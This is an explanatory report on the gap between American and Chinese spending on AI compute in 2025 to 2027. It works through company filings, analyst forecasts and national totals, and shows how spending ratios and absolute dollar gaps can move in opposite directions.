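# The US-China gap in AI compute spending: its size, its trend and the financial risks analysts see in it

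## What AI compute costs and who pays for it in each country

American organisations spend several times as much as Chinese ones on AI compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. Some analysts take this gap as a sign that Chinese companies cannot afford to keep up. Others worry more that American organisations may never earn back what they spend.

Estimates of the gap's size vary widely. According to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026), a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, put China's 2026 spending at about an eighth of America's when counting only the capital spending of big technology companies, and about a quarter when counting AI spending across the whole country. Both figures can be right because other organizations in China also pay for AI, and the spending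 covers more than equipment.

### What the money buys

Training a model means building it from data, and inference means running the finished model for users. Both require a vast amount of arithmetic, which companies run on AI chips, processors built for the purpose such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend line. The chips go into servers, which are mounted in cabinets called racks inside data centres. One standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 chips, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so builders run liquid coolant through plates on the chips and release the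 heat outdoors through large chillers. The data centres also need substations, backup generators and sometimes their own gas plant.

The industry sizes these sites in gigawatts (GW) of either IT power or total facility power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and losses. A site with 1 GW of IT power typically needs about 1.3 GW in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, for the same buildings.

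*The finances of AI*, a later, fuller breakdown by Epoch AI, puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its cost model assumes 1 GW of IT power, GB200 racks throughout, grid electricity, and an American hyperscaler (a company that runs very large cloud data centres) as owner. To compare purchases with running costs, the model spreads each purchase over its working life and adds the cost of capital. Each dollar spent on servers or networking gear then costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar spent on buildings, which last longer, costs 13 cents. The total is $8.5 billion a year, and servers make up 60% of it, or about $5 billion. At 24 cents on the dollar, that implies a purchase price for the servers of roughly $21 billion, a little over half of the $38 billion. Networking, the building, substations and fibre cabling make up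 most of the rest. Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year at the model's assumed price and rate of use.

Newer chips cost more. Young Liu, the chairman of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, put the cost of a site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation at up to $47 billion per gigawatt, with as many as 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The racks would therefore cost $32 billion, more than two-thirds of the total. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to put about 60% of its 2026 capital spending into servers and 40% into data centres and networking, S&P Global (2026) reported. These figures suggest that between half and 70% of the money goes on computing equipment, though their categories do not match exactly. Power and cooling take much of the rest. The brokerage Bernstein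 estimated that mechanical and electrical systems absorb close to a third of total spending, with generators and turbines at about 6% and transformers at about 5%, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

The yearly cost depends most on how long the chips are assumed to stay useful. In Epoch AI's model, it rises from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years, and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. No owner has yet run this generation of chips for that long.

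### Who pays

Most of this money appears in company accounts as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, reported capex of 50.5 billion yuan for the quarter that ended in September 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left from its business after paying for such assets, was minus 34.5 billion yuan that quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Its operating cash flow, the cash its business brought in before capex, was therefore about 16 billion yuan, enough to cover roughly a third of its capex.

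A company in that position has to draw on savings, sell shares or borrow. If it borrows, lenders look at its credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely it is to repay. Moody's, for example, rates Alibaba's bonds. An investment-grade rating lets a company borrow from cautious lenders such as insurers and pension funds. JPMorgan expects the world's large AI companies to raise $450 billion in public investment-grade debt in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*.

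Four companies dominate spending on the American side. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their guidance for 2026 as of the end of October: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Amazon's total also covers warehouses and delivery, so not all of this is AI spending. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft rent out much of their computing capacity to customers, while Meta uses most of its own. These four and Oracle, an older software company that has moved into cloud computing, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. CoreWeave, which is much smaller and more specialised, borrows heavily to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. SpaceX, a newer arrival that owns the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты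 потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The AI developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of the compute they use from these owners. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Supplying compute to an AI developer can involve several companies. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that Epoch AI estimated to cost $32 billion, the data-centre developer Crusoe builds the data centre, Oracle leases it and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing capacity. In such a deal, Oracle takes on a lease commitment, an obligation to pay rent on a data centre that is often signed before the building is finished. Adding the AI developers' rent to the owners' capex would count the same servers twice.

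The Chinese companies that pay for AI compute and publish accounts are Alibaba, Tencent (games and the WeChat app) and Baidu (search). Their capex for the June quarter of 2026 was 67.7 billion, 52.8 billion and 11.4 billion yuan respectively, according to Caixin Global (2026). That totals just under $20 billion, compared with the $44.9 billion that Alphabet alone reported.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is not listed on a stock market and publishes no such accounts, so comparisons based on them leave it out. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* says, citing Moody's, which cited a Bloomberg report, that ByteDance planned capex of up to $70 billion for 2026. If the figure is right, ByteDance alone spends nearly as much as the other three combined at their June-quarter pace.

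The Chinese state also pays. The three state telecom companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are to build a national network of AI data centres around Huawei chips, according to Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*. Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up state-backed AI laboratories and pilot zones. In January 2025, Chinese officials projected that building the country's data infrastructure would attract about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, put this at roughly $60 billion a year and called it "peanuts" beside the $760 billion it expected from American hyperscalers in 2026 alone. The projection covers total investment, so it may include spending that companies already report. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) judged that subsidised compute and other state support would speed up Chinese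 AI, but also found waste, including inefficient allocation of chips among companies.

### What Chinese companies are able to buy

American export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips, even if they have the money. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips and of the tools for making such chips. Nvidia designed slower versions for its Chinese customers, but the US government barred those too in October 2023. Nvidia then offered a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share of the proceeds. The Chinese government then limited H200 imports to protect its own chip industry, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

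Domestic supply does not make up the shortfall. Huawei designs the strongest Chinese AI chips and SMIC, a state-controlled manufacturer, makes them, but export controls keep the best chipmaking equipment from both. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* argues that Chinese investment has been limited partly by a lack of things to buy, not a lack of capital. If so, low Chinese capex is weak evidence that Chinese companies are short of money. Some of them also rent chips outside China through the cloud, and that spending is counted as rent rather than capex.

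A dollar also buys different amounts of computing in the two countries. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI uses each chip's highest rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic and warns that real performance varies with the work. Peak speed doesn't account for the time chips often spend idle while waiting for data from memory.

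ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compared the cost of the same 400-megawatt data centre in both countries, allowing for memory. Construction cost $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. The power supply could run 520 of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems, costing $4.2 billion in total, or 2,154 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, costing $5.6 billion. Huawei's system is faster than one Nvidia rack but uses about four times the power, so the site can run far fewer of them. The Chinese site therefore cost about two-thirds as much as the American one but provided about half the compute, or roughly a quarter less per dollar.

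That last result depends heavily on the price assumed for the American site. ChinaTalk's figures work out at $24 billion per gigawatt of facility power, well below Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of about $30 billion. At Epoch AI's price, the site would cost $12 billion and its advantage per dollar would almost vanish. ChinaTalk's figures also suggest that $13.8 billion of H200 hardware would bring a Chinese site to about nine-tenths of the American output at well over one and a half times the cost, which conflicts with its conclusion that H200 chips would bring the site close to American value for money. Its finding on quantity is firmer. At the time of writing, Huawei had not built a single CloudMatrix 384 entirely from Chinese parts and depended on a shrinking stockpile of foreign memory.

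### Ratio and absolute gap

People in the debate often use two measures to compare American and Chinese spending. The spending ratio is American spending divided by Chinese spending for the same year and kind of spending. The absolute gap is American spending minus Chinese spending, in dollars. The two measures can move in opposite directions.

The ratio of American to Chinese spending falls whenever Chinese spending grows at a faster percentage rate, even if the dollar gap widens. Suppose, with invented figures, that America spends $100 billion in one year and China spends $10 billion. The ratio is 10 and the gap is $90 billion. The next year, American spending grows by 100% to $200 billion and Chinese spending grows by 150% to $25 billion. The ratio falls to 8, but the gap nearly doubles to $175 billion. For the gap to shrink in this example, Chinese spending would have to grow by more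 than 1,000% in a year, over ten times the American rate.

Forecasts of electrical capacity show the same pattern on a smaller scale. At the end of 2025, the United States had 52 GW of data-centre capacity and China had 28 GW, according to International Energy Agency figures in Caixin Global. By 2030, they are forecast to reach 100 GW and 67 GW. The ratio of US to Chinese capacity would fall from about 1.9 to 1.5, while the gap would widen from 24 GW to 33 GW.

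## Company accounts and analysts' forecasts of capital spending

Most published ratios of American to Chinese AI spending start from company accounts. An analyst chooses a list of companies on each side, adds up the capital spending they report and converts the Chinese total into dollars. If the year is not over, the analyst also needs figures for the remaining months, either from the companies' guidance or from a forecast. The result depends heavily on which companies are on the list.

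### One quarter worked from the filings

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 131.9 billion yuan on capital spending in April to June 2026, more than double the 61.6 billion of a year earlier. The total is $19.4 billion at 6.7851 yuan to the dollar, the Federal Reserve's rate for 30 June, which Alibaba and Baidu both use to convert their accounts. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) and Baidu's results (2026) confirm the figures that Caixin Global gave for the three companies.

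On the American side, Alphabet (2026) bought $44.9 billion of property and equipment in the same quarter. Meta (2026) reported capex of $31.1 billion, or $30.1 billion without principal payments on finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Leases make a far larger difference for Microsoft, whose capex was $41 billion with finance leases, according to Quartz (2026). Caixin Global gives $31.9 billion, which probably covers only the cash Microsoft paid for property and equipment. The three American companies therefore spent between $107 billion and $117 billion, or 5.5 to 6.0 times as much as the three Chinese ones.

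Including Amazon raises the ratio of US to Chinese capex considerably. Lee (2026), in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, puts the combined capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google at $164.9 billion for the quarter, 8.5 times the Chinese total. Subtracting the other three companies' capex leaves $48–58 billion for Amazon, depending on which Microsoft figure Lee's total includes.

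Including ByteDance lowers the ratio again, but by an uncertain amount, because press reports of its 2026 plans differ by a factor of three. According to GMT Eight's *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026), ByteDance's preliminary plan for the year was 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion. By May it had raised the plan to more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion, partly because memory chips had become more expensive. Later that month, reports put the figure at up to $70 billion. Reuters had earlier reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026, but only if Nvidia could sell it the H200, so that spending may never happen.

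The table below spreads ByteDance's plans evenly over four quarters and shows how the same three months produce very different ratios.

| Companies counted, April–June 2026 | American capex ($bn) | Chinese capex ($bn) | Spending ratio | Absolute gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft; Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 117.0 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 97.6 |
| The same, plus Amazon | 164.9 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 145.5 |
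| The same, plus Amazon, and ByteDance at 200 billion yuan a year | 164.9 | 26.8 | 6.2 | 138.1 |
| The same, plus Amazon, and ByteDance at $70 billion a year | 164.9 | 36.9 | 4.5 | 128.0 |

Adding ByteDance at its highest reported plan nearly halves the ratio, from 8.5 to 4.5. The absolute gap shrinks by only 12%.

Much of the difference in spending comes from the size of the companies. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft (2026) had combined revenue of $270.6 billion in the quarter, 3.6 times the $74.4 billion of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The American companies also spent a larger share of their revenue on capex, 43% against 26%, which is about 1.7 times the Chinese share. Multiplying 3.6 by 1.7 gives the roughly sixfold difference in capex.

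The share of revenue that Chinese companies spend on capex has risen quickly. UBS Securities found from third-quarter 2025 accounts that big Chinese cloud companies put 10% of their revenue into capex and their American counterparts 27% (Liu, 2025, *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*). By mid-2026, the Chinese companies were spending about as large a share of their revenue as the American ones had nine months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the company lists may differ and retail companies such as Alibaba earn large revenues with relatively little computing equipment.

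### Estimates for the full year

The 2026 capital spending guidance that Fitzgerald listed at the end of October for four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, adds up to $720–740 billion. When companies revise their guidance, the changes are usually modest. In July, for example, Alphabet raised its range by $15 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The Chinese total takes more guesswork. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter, by Lee's figures, and 131.9 billion in the second. If they kept up the second-quarter pace for the rest of the year, they would spend about 460 billion yuan, or $68 billion. American spending would then be almost 11 times as high. Adding 200 billion yuan for ByteDance would raise the Chinese total to $97 billion and lower the ratio to 7.5. Adding $70 billion for ByteDance instead would raise the total to $138 billion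 and lower the ratio to 5.3.

Spending could grow faster or slower than assumed. Tencent's management signalled a further increase in the second half as more Chinese-designed chips become available, according to SentiSense's *Tencent Posts Q2 Revenue Growth, But AI Spending Drives Earnings Miss*, but Alibaba's capex fell by a quarter in the three months to September. Analysts have also badly misjudged these companies' spending over much shorter periods. They expected Tencent to spend about 32 billion yuan in the June quarter, and it spent 65% more than that.

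Banks, investment managers and rating agencies have also published estimates, and most fall within the range of this rough calculation. UBS put the 2025 capex of leading Chinese internet companies at about 400 billion yuan ($56.6 billion), a tenth of what their American peers spent. Capital Group, an American investment manager, put Chinese spending in 2025 at $57 billion and American spending at $425 billion, according to Lee. The UBS ratio implies American spending of about $570 billion, roughly $140 billion more than Capital Group counted. A longer list of American companies or generous rounding could explain the difference.

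Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2025 that leading Chinese internet companies would invest more than $70 billion in AI in 2026, Lee reported. That was 15–20% of what forecasters then expected from American hyperscalers, which implies that the American companies would spend five to seven times as much. A later Goldman estimate, in Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), puts spending at about $102 billion for four Chinese companies and about $764 billion for five American ones, or 7.5 times as much. Expected Chinese spending rose by nearly half between the two estimates, and expected American spending rose by more. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same kinds of spending.

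| Estimate and where it appeared | Year | American companies | Chinese companies | American spending ($bn) | Chinese spending ($bn) | Ratio | Gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, in Liu | 2025 | "US peers" | Leading internet companies | about 570 (implied) | 57 | about 10 | about 510 |
| Capital Group, in Lee | 2025 | Major technology companies | Major technology companies | 425 | 57 | 7.5 | 368 |
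| Capital Group, in Lee | 2026 | Major technology companies | Major technology companies | 791 | 118 | 6.7 | 673 |
| Goldman Sachs, late 2025, in Lee | 2026 | Hyperscalers | Leading internet companies | 350–470 (implied) | over 70 | 5–7 | 280–400 |
| Goldman Sachs, later estimate, in Live Trading News | 2026 | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance | 764 | 102 | 7.5 | 662 |
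| South China Morning Post, in GMT Eight | 2026 | Largest technology companies | Cloud companies | over 700 | about 105 | about 7 | about 600 |
| Moody's, in Caixin Global | 2026 | Six largest hyperscalers | Leading technology companies | over 785 | 140–165 | 4.8–5.6 | 620–645 |
| Moody's, in Caixin Global | 2027 | Six largest hyperscalers | Leading technology companies | up to about 1,000 | 140–165 | 6.1–7.1 | 835–860 |

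Based on Moody's figures, Caixin Global puts US capital spending in 2026 at roughly six times China's. That fits only the low end of the range for Chinese spending, and at the high end the ratio is below five.

Estimates for 2026 made during that year agree fairly closely on American spending, at $700 billion to $791 billion, but much less on Chinese spending. ByteDance probably accounts for most of the difference. Goldman's $102 billion is close to the sum of the three listed companies' spending at their June-quarter pace and ByteDance's 200-billion-yuan plan. Moody's range starts at about the total reached by using ByteDance's $70 billion plan instead, a figure Moody's has cited. In late August, NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2* still gave ByteDance's plan as 200 billion yuan.

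### Whether the gap is narrowing

According to Capital Group's figures, American capex grows by 86% in 2026 and Chinese capex by 107%. The ratio of American to Chinese capex therefore falls from 7.5 to 6.7, but the gap grows from $368 billion to $673 billion. The American companies' increase of $366 billion is about three times the Chinese companies' total capex in 2026. To keep the gap at its 2025 size, the Chinese companies would have to spend $423 billion in 2026, more than seven times their 2025 total.

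Other estimates show a smaller fall in the ratio, or none. Live Trading News cites growth of more than 80% for Chinese hyperscalers and about 76% for American ones, which would barely change the ratio. Goldman's later ratio for 2026, 7.5, is the same as Capital Group's for 2025. Moody's 2026 figures, however, would mean a large fall. Whether the ratio fell in 2026 therefore depends largely on how much one private company actually spends. The gap in dollars widens whatever that company spends, and is at least $620 billion for 2026 even if Chinese companies spend $165 billion, the most that Moody's expects.

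Moody's forecasts also suggest that any narrowing may be brief. The agency expects Chinese capex to stay between $140 billion and $165 billion in 2027, while American capex could approach $1 trillion, which would raise the ratio of American to Chinese capex to between 6.1 and 7.1. Even if Chinese companies moved from the bottom of their range in 2026 to the top in 2027, American spending above about $925 billion would still raise the ratio. Alphabet has already told investors to expect a further increase in its capex in 2027, according to S&P Global.

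The companies' accounts for the first half of 2026 are mixed evidence on whether the gap is narrowing. Alphabet and Meta both publish half-year totals for purchases of property and equipment, which allow a rough comparison with spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. At a constant exchange rate, the ratio of the two American companies' spending to that of the three Chinese companies fell from 4.3 in the June quarter of 2025 to 3.9 in the June quarter of 2026. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, however, it rose from 4.0 to 4.5. The results conflict because the Chinese companies spend unevenly. Their combined capital spending grew by only 18% year on year in the first quarter, then more than doubled in the second. Alibaba partly attributed its own increase to "fluctuations in procurement cycles". A single quarter is poor evidence of a trend, and the June quarter of 2026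 was unusually favourable to the view that China was catching up.

A longer series suggests that the ratio of American to Chinese spending rose for several years before it levelled off or fell. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* summarised an article by the Jinduan Research Institute, a Chinese research group, that compared Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with seven Chinese internet companies. The American companies spent six times as much as the Chinese companies in 2020 and ten times as much in 2024. Over five years, the American companies spent 5.36 trillion yuan and the Chinese companies 630 billion, a ratio of 8.5.

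Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, warned that articles of this kind often give no sources. He also found the choice of companies odd, because Jinduan counted the video company Kuaishou but not ByteDance, its larger rival. The list also includes JD.com and Meituan, whose main businesses are retail and delivery. The series is therefore not directly comparable with the estimates for 2025 and 2026, and the size of any fall since 2024 is uncertain.

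Jinduan also blamed Chinese companies' lower spending on their handing money to shareholders instead of investing it, and called American export controls an excuse. By Jinduan's count, Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments in 2024, more than double its capex.

Tencent's dividends and buybacks fell from about 71 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to 63 billion in the first half of 2026, while its capex rose from 47 billion to 85 billion. Tencent did shift its priorities towards capex, but the cut in payouts was only about 8 billion yuan and capex rose by 38 billion, so most of the extra money came from elsewhere.

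### Where capex misstates AI spending

Capex is also an imperfect measure of a company's AI spending, because some of it has nothing to do with AI. The totals include Amazon's warehouses, as well as offices, land use rights and some intellectual property at Tencent. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in the June quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly AI chips and ordinary processors, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Most of the companies do not publish a separate figure for AI, so analysts usually compare the total capex of US and Chinese companies and assume that the AI share is similar.

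Higher capex can also reflect higher prices. Alibaba's capex rose by 75% in the year to the June quarter, which the company attributed partly to more expensive chip components, so the amount of equipment it bought probably rose by less than 75%. American companies buy from some of the same suppliers, so rising prices inflate both countries' totals, though not necessarily by the same proportion.

Prepayments cause a larger distortion on the Chinese side. Tencent reported free cash flow of minus 13.8 billion yuan for the June quarter and said it would have been 37.6 billion without prepayments for compute. The prepayments therefore came to about 51.4 billion yuan, almost as much as Tencent's capex for the quarter. NextFin News treats them as part of the 59.3 billion yuan that Tencent paid out for capex, but Tencent's filing lists them under operating cash flow, so they come on top of its capex.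 Adding them brings the three Chinese companies' total for the quarter to $27 billion and lowers the ratio, with Amazon included, from 8.5 to 6.1.

Whether an analyst should add the prepayments to capex depends on what Tencent receives for them. If they buy equipment that Tencent will own, that equipment may appear as capex when it arrives, and adding the prepayments would then count it twice. If they pay for rented capacity, they will never appear as capex, and the usual ratio understates what Tencent spends on compute.

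Even the ordinary capex figures mix two ways of counting. Tencent invested 52.8 billion yuan during the quarter but paid 59.3 billion in cash. Alphabet's figure comes from its cash flow statement, so Tencent's cash figure is the closer match. Using it lowers the ratio of the three American companies' capex to that of the three Chinese companies from 6.0 to 5.7.

Leases distort the American totals more than the Chinese ones. The investment blog techstock01 explains in *Microsoft* that capex includes finance leases but not operating leases. The classification depends partly on how much of a building's useful life the lease covers. In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the life it assumes for its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of a building's assumed life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. According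 to CFO Dive, the change lowered the company's 2026 capex forecast from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its plans stayed largely the same.

Chinese companies lease too. In the first half of 2026, the value of Baidu's leased assets doubled from 9.3 billion yuan to 18.6 billion, an increase equal to more than half of its capex for the period. Its lease liabilities barely rose, which suggests it paid for most of the new leases in advance. The effect on the national comparison is small because Baidu is much smaller than the other companies.

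Capex also excludes equipment that a company builds for sale. Alphabet now sells systems built on its TPU chips, and its inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $10 billion in the first half of 2026. Any AI hardware in that inventory will eventually appear in the accounts of its buyer, which may be in a different country.

Currency movements slightly affect the dollar totals. UBS's December 2025 estimate used a rate of about 7.07 yuan to the dollar, and by the end of June 2026 the rate was 6.79. The stronger yuan makes the same Chinese spending about 4% larger in dollars, so comparing dollar totals for 2025 and 2026 overstates its growth.

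Fiscal years can introduce bigger errors. Microsoft's year ends in June, and its capex for fiscal 2026 was $145.3 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about $30 billion less than its July forecast for calendar 2026. Alibaba's fiscal year ends in March, so its *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) also covers fiscal 2026. NextFin News puts Alibaba's capex for that year at about 126 billion yuan. A table that used this figure for "2026" would leave out the June quarter, in which Alibaba spent more than half that amount.

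## National totals that add state, telecom and start-up money

Comparisons based on company accounts usually cover three or four Chinese internet companies. They leave out the state telecoms, Huawei, smaller cloud companies and local governments, which also build data centres. In America a handful of hyperscalers make most of the investment, so counting only a few companies leaves out less of the total.

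Totals that leave out state, telecom and start-up money can miss a lot of Chinese spending. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* (2026) puts American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure since 2022 at more than $865 billion, about 13 times the roughly $67 billion spent by Chinese companies. Aberdeen warned that the Chinese figure may be too low because state-backed telecoms and many other companies also build AI infrastructure. It is almost certainly too low, since Capital Group counted $57 billion of Chinese spending in 2025 alone.

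### Counts that include the telecoms

Adding the missing buyers does not always narrow the gap. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, included Huawei and the three telecoms on the Chinese side. It found that American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data-centre infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The 2025 ratio is higher than Capital Group's 7.5, even though Capital Group counted only technology companies. Rhodium tried to exclude spending on things other than data centres, such as warehouses and phone masts, and also counted some smaller American companies.

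A Renmin University team led by Zhang Yu expected China's technology giants and the three telecoms to invest 490 billion yuan (roughly $69 billion) in AI in 2025, about 58% more than in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That is about 90 billion yuan more than UBS counted for the leading internet companies. If the telecoms account for the whole difference, including them raises the Chinese total by a little over a fifth. Capital Group's figure for America, $425 billion, is about six times the Renmin figure.

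The Renmin estimate was a forecast, and only parts of it can be checked against later accounts. China Banking News took Alibaba's three-year investment plan to mean nearly 130 billion yuan a year. Alibaba spent about 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, so that part of the forecast was close.

Rhodium estimated that Chinese capital spending on AI infrastructure would rise by 103% in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, or about $138.5 billion, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. Rhodium put American data-centre investment at about $800 billion, 5.8 times as much. Its ratio for 2025 was 10, but the two ratios almost certainly cover different kinds of spending, so the drop doesn't show how much China narrowed the gap. If they covered the same spending, American spending would grow by only about 18% in 2026, whereas Capital Group expects 86%.

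Rhodium also has a higher forecast for 2027. It expects Chinese spending to pass 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $178 billion, while Moody's expects no more than $165 billion. If American spending approaches $1 trillion, as Moody's thinks it could, it would be about 5.6 times Rhodium's forecast for China, nearly the same ratio as in 2026.

### The China Finance 40 Forum's estimate

The China Finance 40 Forum's research team published the broadest of these estimates in November 2026. The team considered the one-eighth ratio of Chinese to US spending by big technology companies incomplete. It put AI spending across China at $220 billion, about a quarter of the $840 billion in the United States, The Korea Times reported. The Chinese total consists of $160 billion of capital expenditure and $60 billion for training and inference.

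The one-quarter ratio is a fair comparison only if the $840 billion also includes training and inference. The Korea Times gives no breakdown, but other estimates suggest that it includes little or none. Forecasts of capex for the largest American hyperscalers alone run from about $760 billion to $790 billion, which leaves $50–80 billion for every other American buyer of AI equipment and for all training and inference. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate. If the $840 billion is essentially capex, the comparable Chinese figure is $160 billion, or 19% of the American total.

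It also makes sense to leave training and inference spending out of both countries' totals. Equipment accounts for most of the cost of training or running a model, so adding a developer's rent to the owner's capex counts most of the same servers twice. The exception is compute that Chinese companies rent from foreign owners outside China, because no Chinese company records the capex. Some of the $60 billion may be rent of this kind, but the published figures do not show how much.

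The $160 billion may be too low. An eighth of $760–790 billion is $95–99 billion, so the Forum's figures imply that large technology companies spend just under $100 billion and everyone else in China spends a little over $60 billion. Caixin Global reported that Moody's expects the leading technology companies alone to spend $140–165 billion. If Moody's is right about those companies and the Forum about everyone else, Chinese capex is $200–225 billion. That would be roughly a quarter of $840 billion, so the Forum's headline would be about right, though for a different reason.

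| Count for 2026 | Chinese spending ($bn) | American spending ($bn) | Chinese share | Spending ratio | Absolute gap ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, with Chinese training and inference | 220 | 840 | 26% | 3.8 | 620 |
| Forum, Chinese capex only | 160 | 840 | 19% | 5.3 | 680 |
| Rhodium, AI infrastructure, in World Journal | 138.5 | about 800 | 17% | 5.8 | about 660 |
| Moody's for leading companies, plus $60bn for other Chinese buyers | 200–225 | 840 | 24–27% | 3.7–4.2 | 615–640 |

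The ratios in the table range from 3.7 to 5.8, but the dollar gap stays between $615 billion and $680 billion. As with ByteDance, counting more Chinese buyers changes the ratio far more than the dollar gap.

"American spending" can mean spending by American companies or spending in America, and the two differ because hyperscalers build data centres all over the world. Microsoft, for example, planned to put only "more than half" of its roughly $80 billion of AI data-centre investment in fiscal 2025 into the United States (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*). The Forum describes its Chinese total as domestic spending, while its American total of $840 billion is close to what American companies spend worldwide. If a fifth of that went abroad, spending inside the United States would be $672 billion, and the ratio to Chinese capex of $160 billion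 would be 4.2 instead of 5.3. The worldwide figure is better for comparing the two countries' companies, since American companies control what they build abroad.

### The two-trillion-yuan plan and double counting

Some commentators expect the Chinese state to close the gap. On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan, or $295 billion, over five years on a national network of data centres in which at least 80% of the chips would be Chinese. Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) pointed out that this was the same 2 trillion yuan that officials had projected in January 2025. In August 2026 Lee still described the plan's details as unsettled.

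If the plan's five years began in 2025, companies have already spent some of the money and their accounts include it. An analyst who treated the plan as new and added $60 billion a year to existing forecasts would then overstate China's spending.

The projection also covers investment from all sources. The state telecoms would pay for much of the network, and private companies may pay for some of it. The Renmin estimate already includes the telecoms' spending.

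National totals can count the same money more than once. Suppose, as an invented example, that China Telecom builds a data centre for 10 billion yuan, using 3 billion of its own cash, a 5 billion loan from a state bank and 2 billion from a government fund. The company reports 10 billion of capex, the ministry counts 10 billion towards its plan, the bank reports 5 billion of technology lending and the fund reports 2 billion of investment. Adding these four figures gives 27 billion yuan for a building that cost 10 billion. If a start-up then raises 1 billion yuan from investors and spends it on renting servers there, counting both the fundraising and the rent brings the total to 29 billion.

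The safest method is to count equipment once, when its owner buys it, and to treat budgets, loans and share sales as sources of the owner's money. This rule excludes several large Chinese figures from the comparison. The government's 2025 science and technology budget was 1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News, but it covered every field of science. Outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology companies totalled 3.27 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, but they had built up over years, and most of those companies probably have little to do with AI compute.

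A state venture fund announced in March 2025 is another example. A timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey, lists it as a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. China Banking News reported that officials described it as a way to "drive nearly one trillion yuan in regional and private capital". A trillion yuan was worth about $138 billion at the time. The $138 billion therefore seems to be the total the government hoped to raise from local governments, private investors and its own budget.

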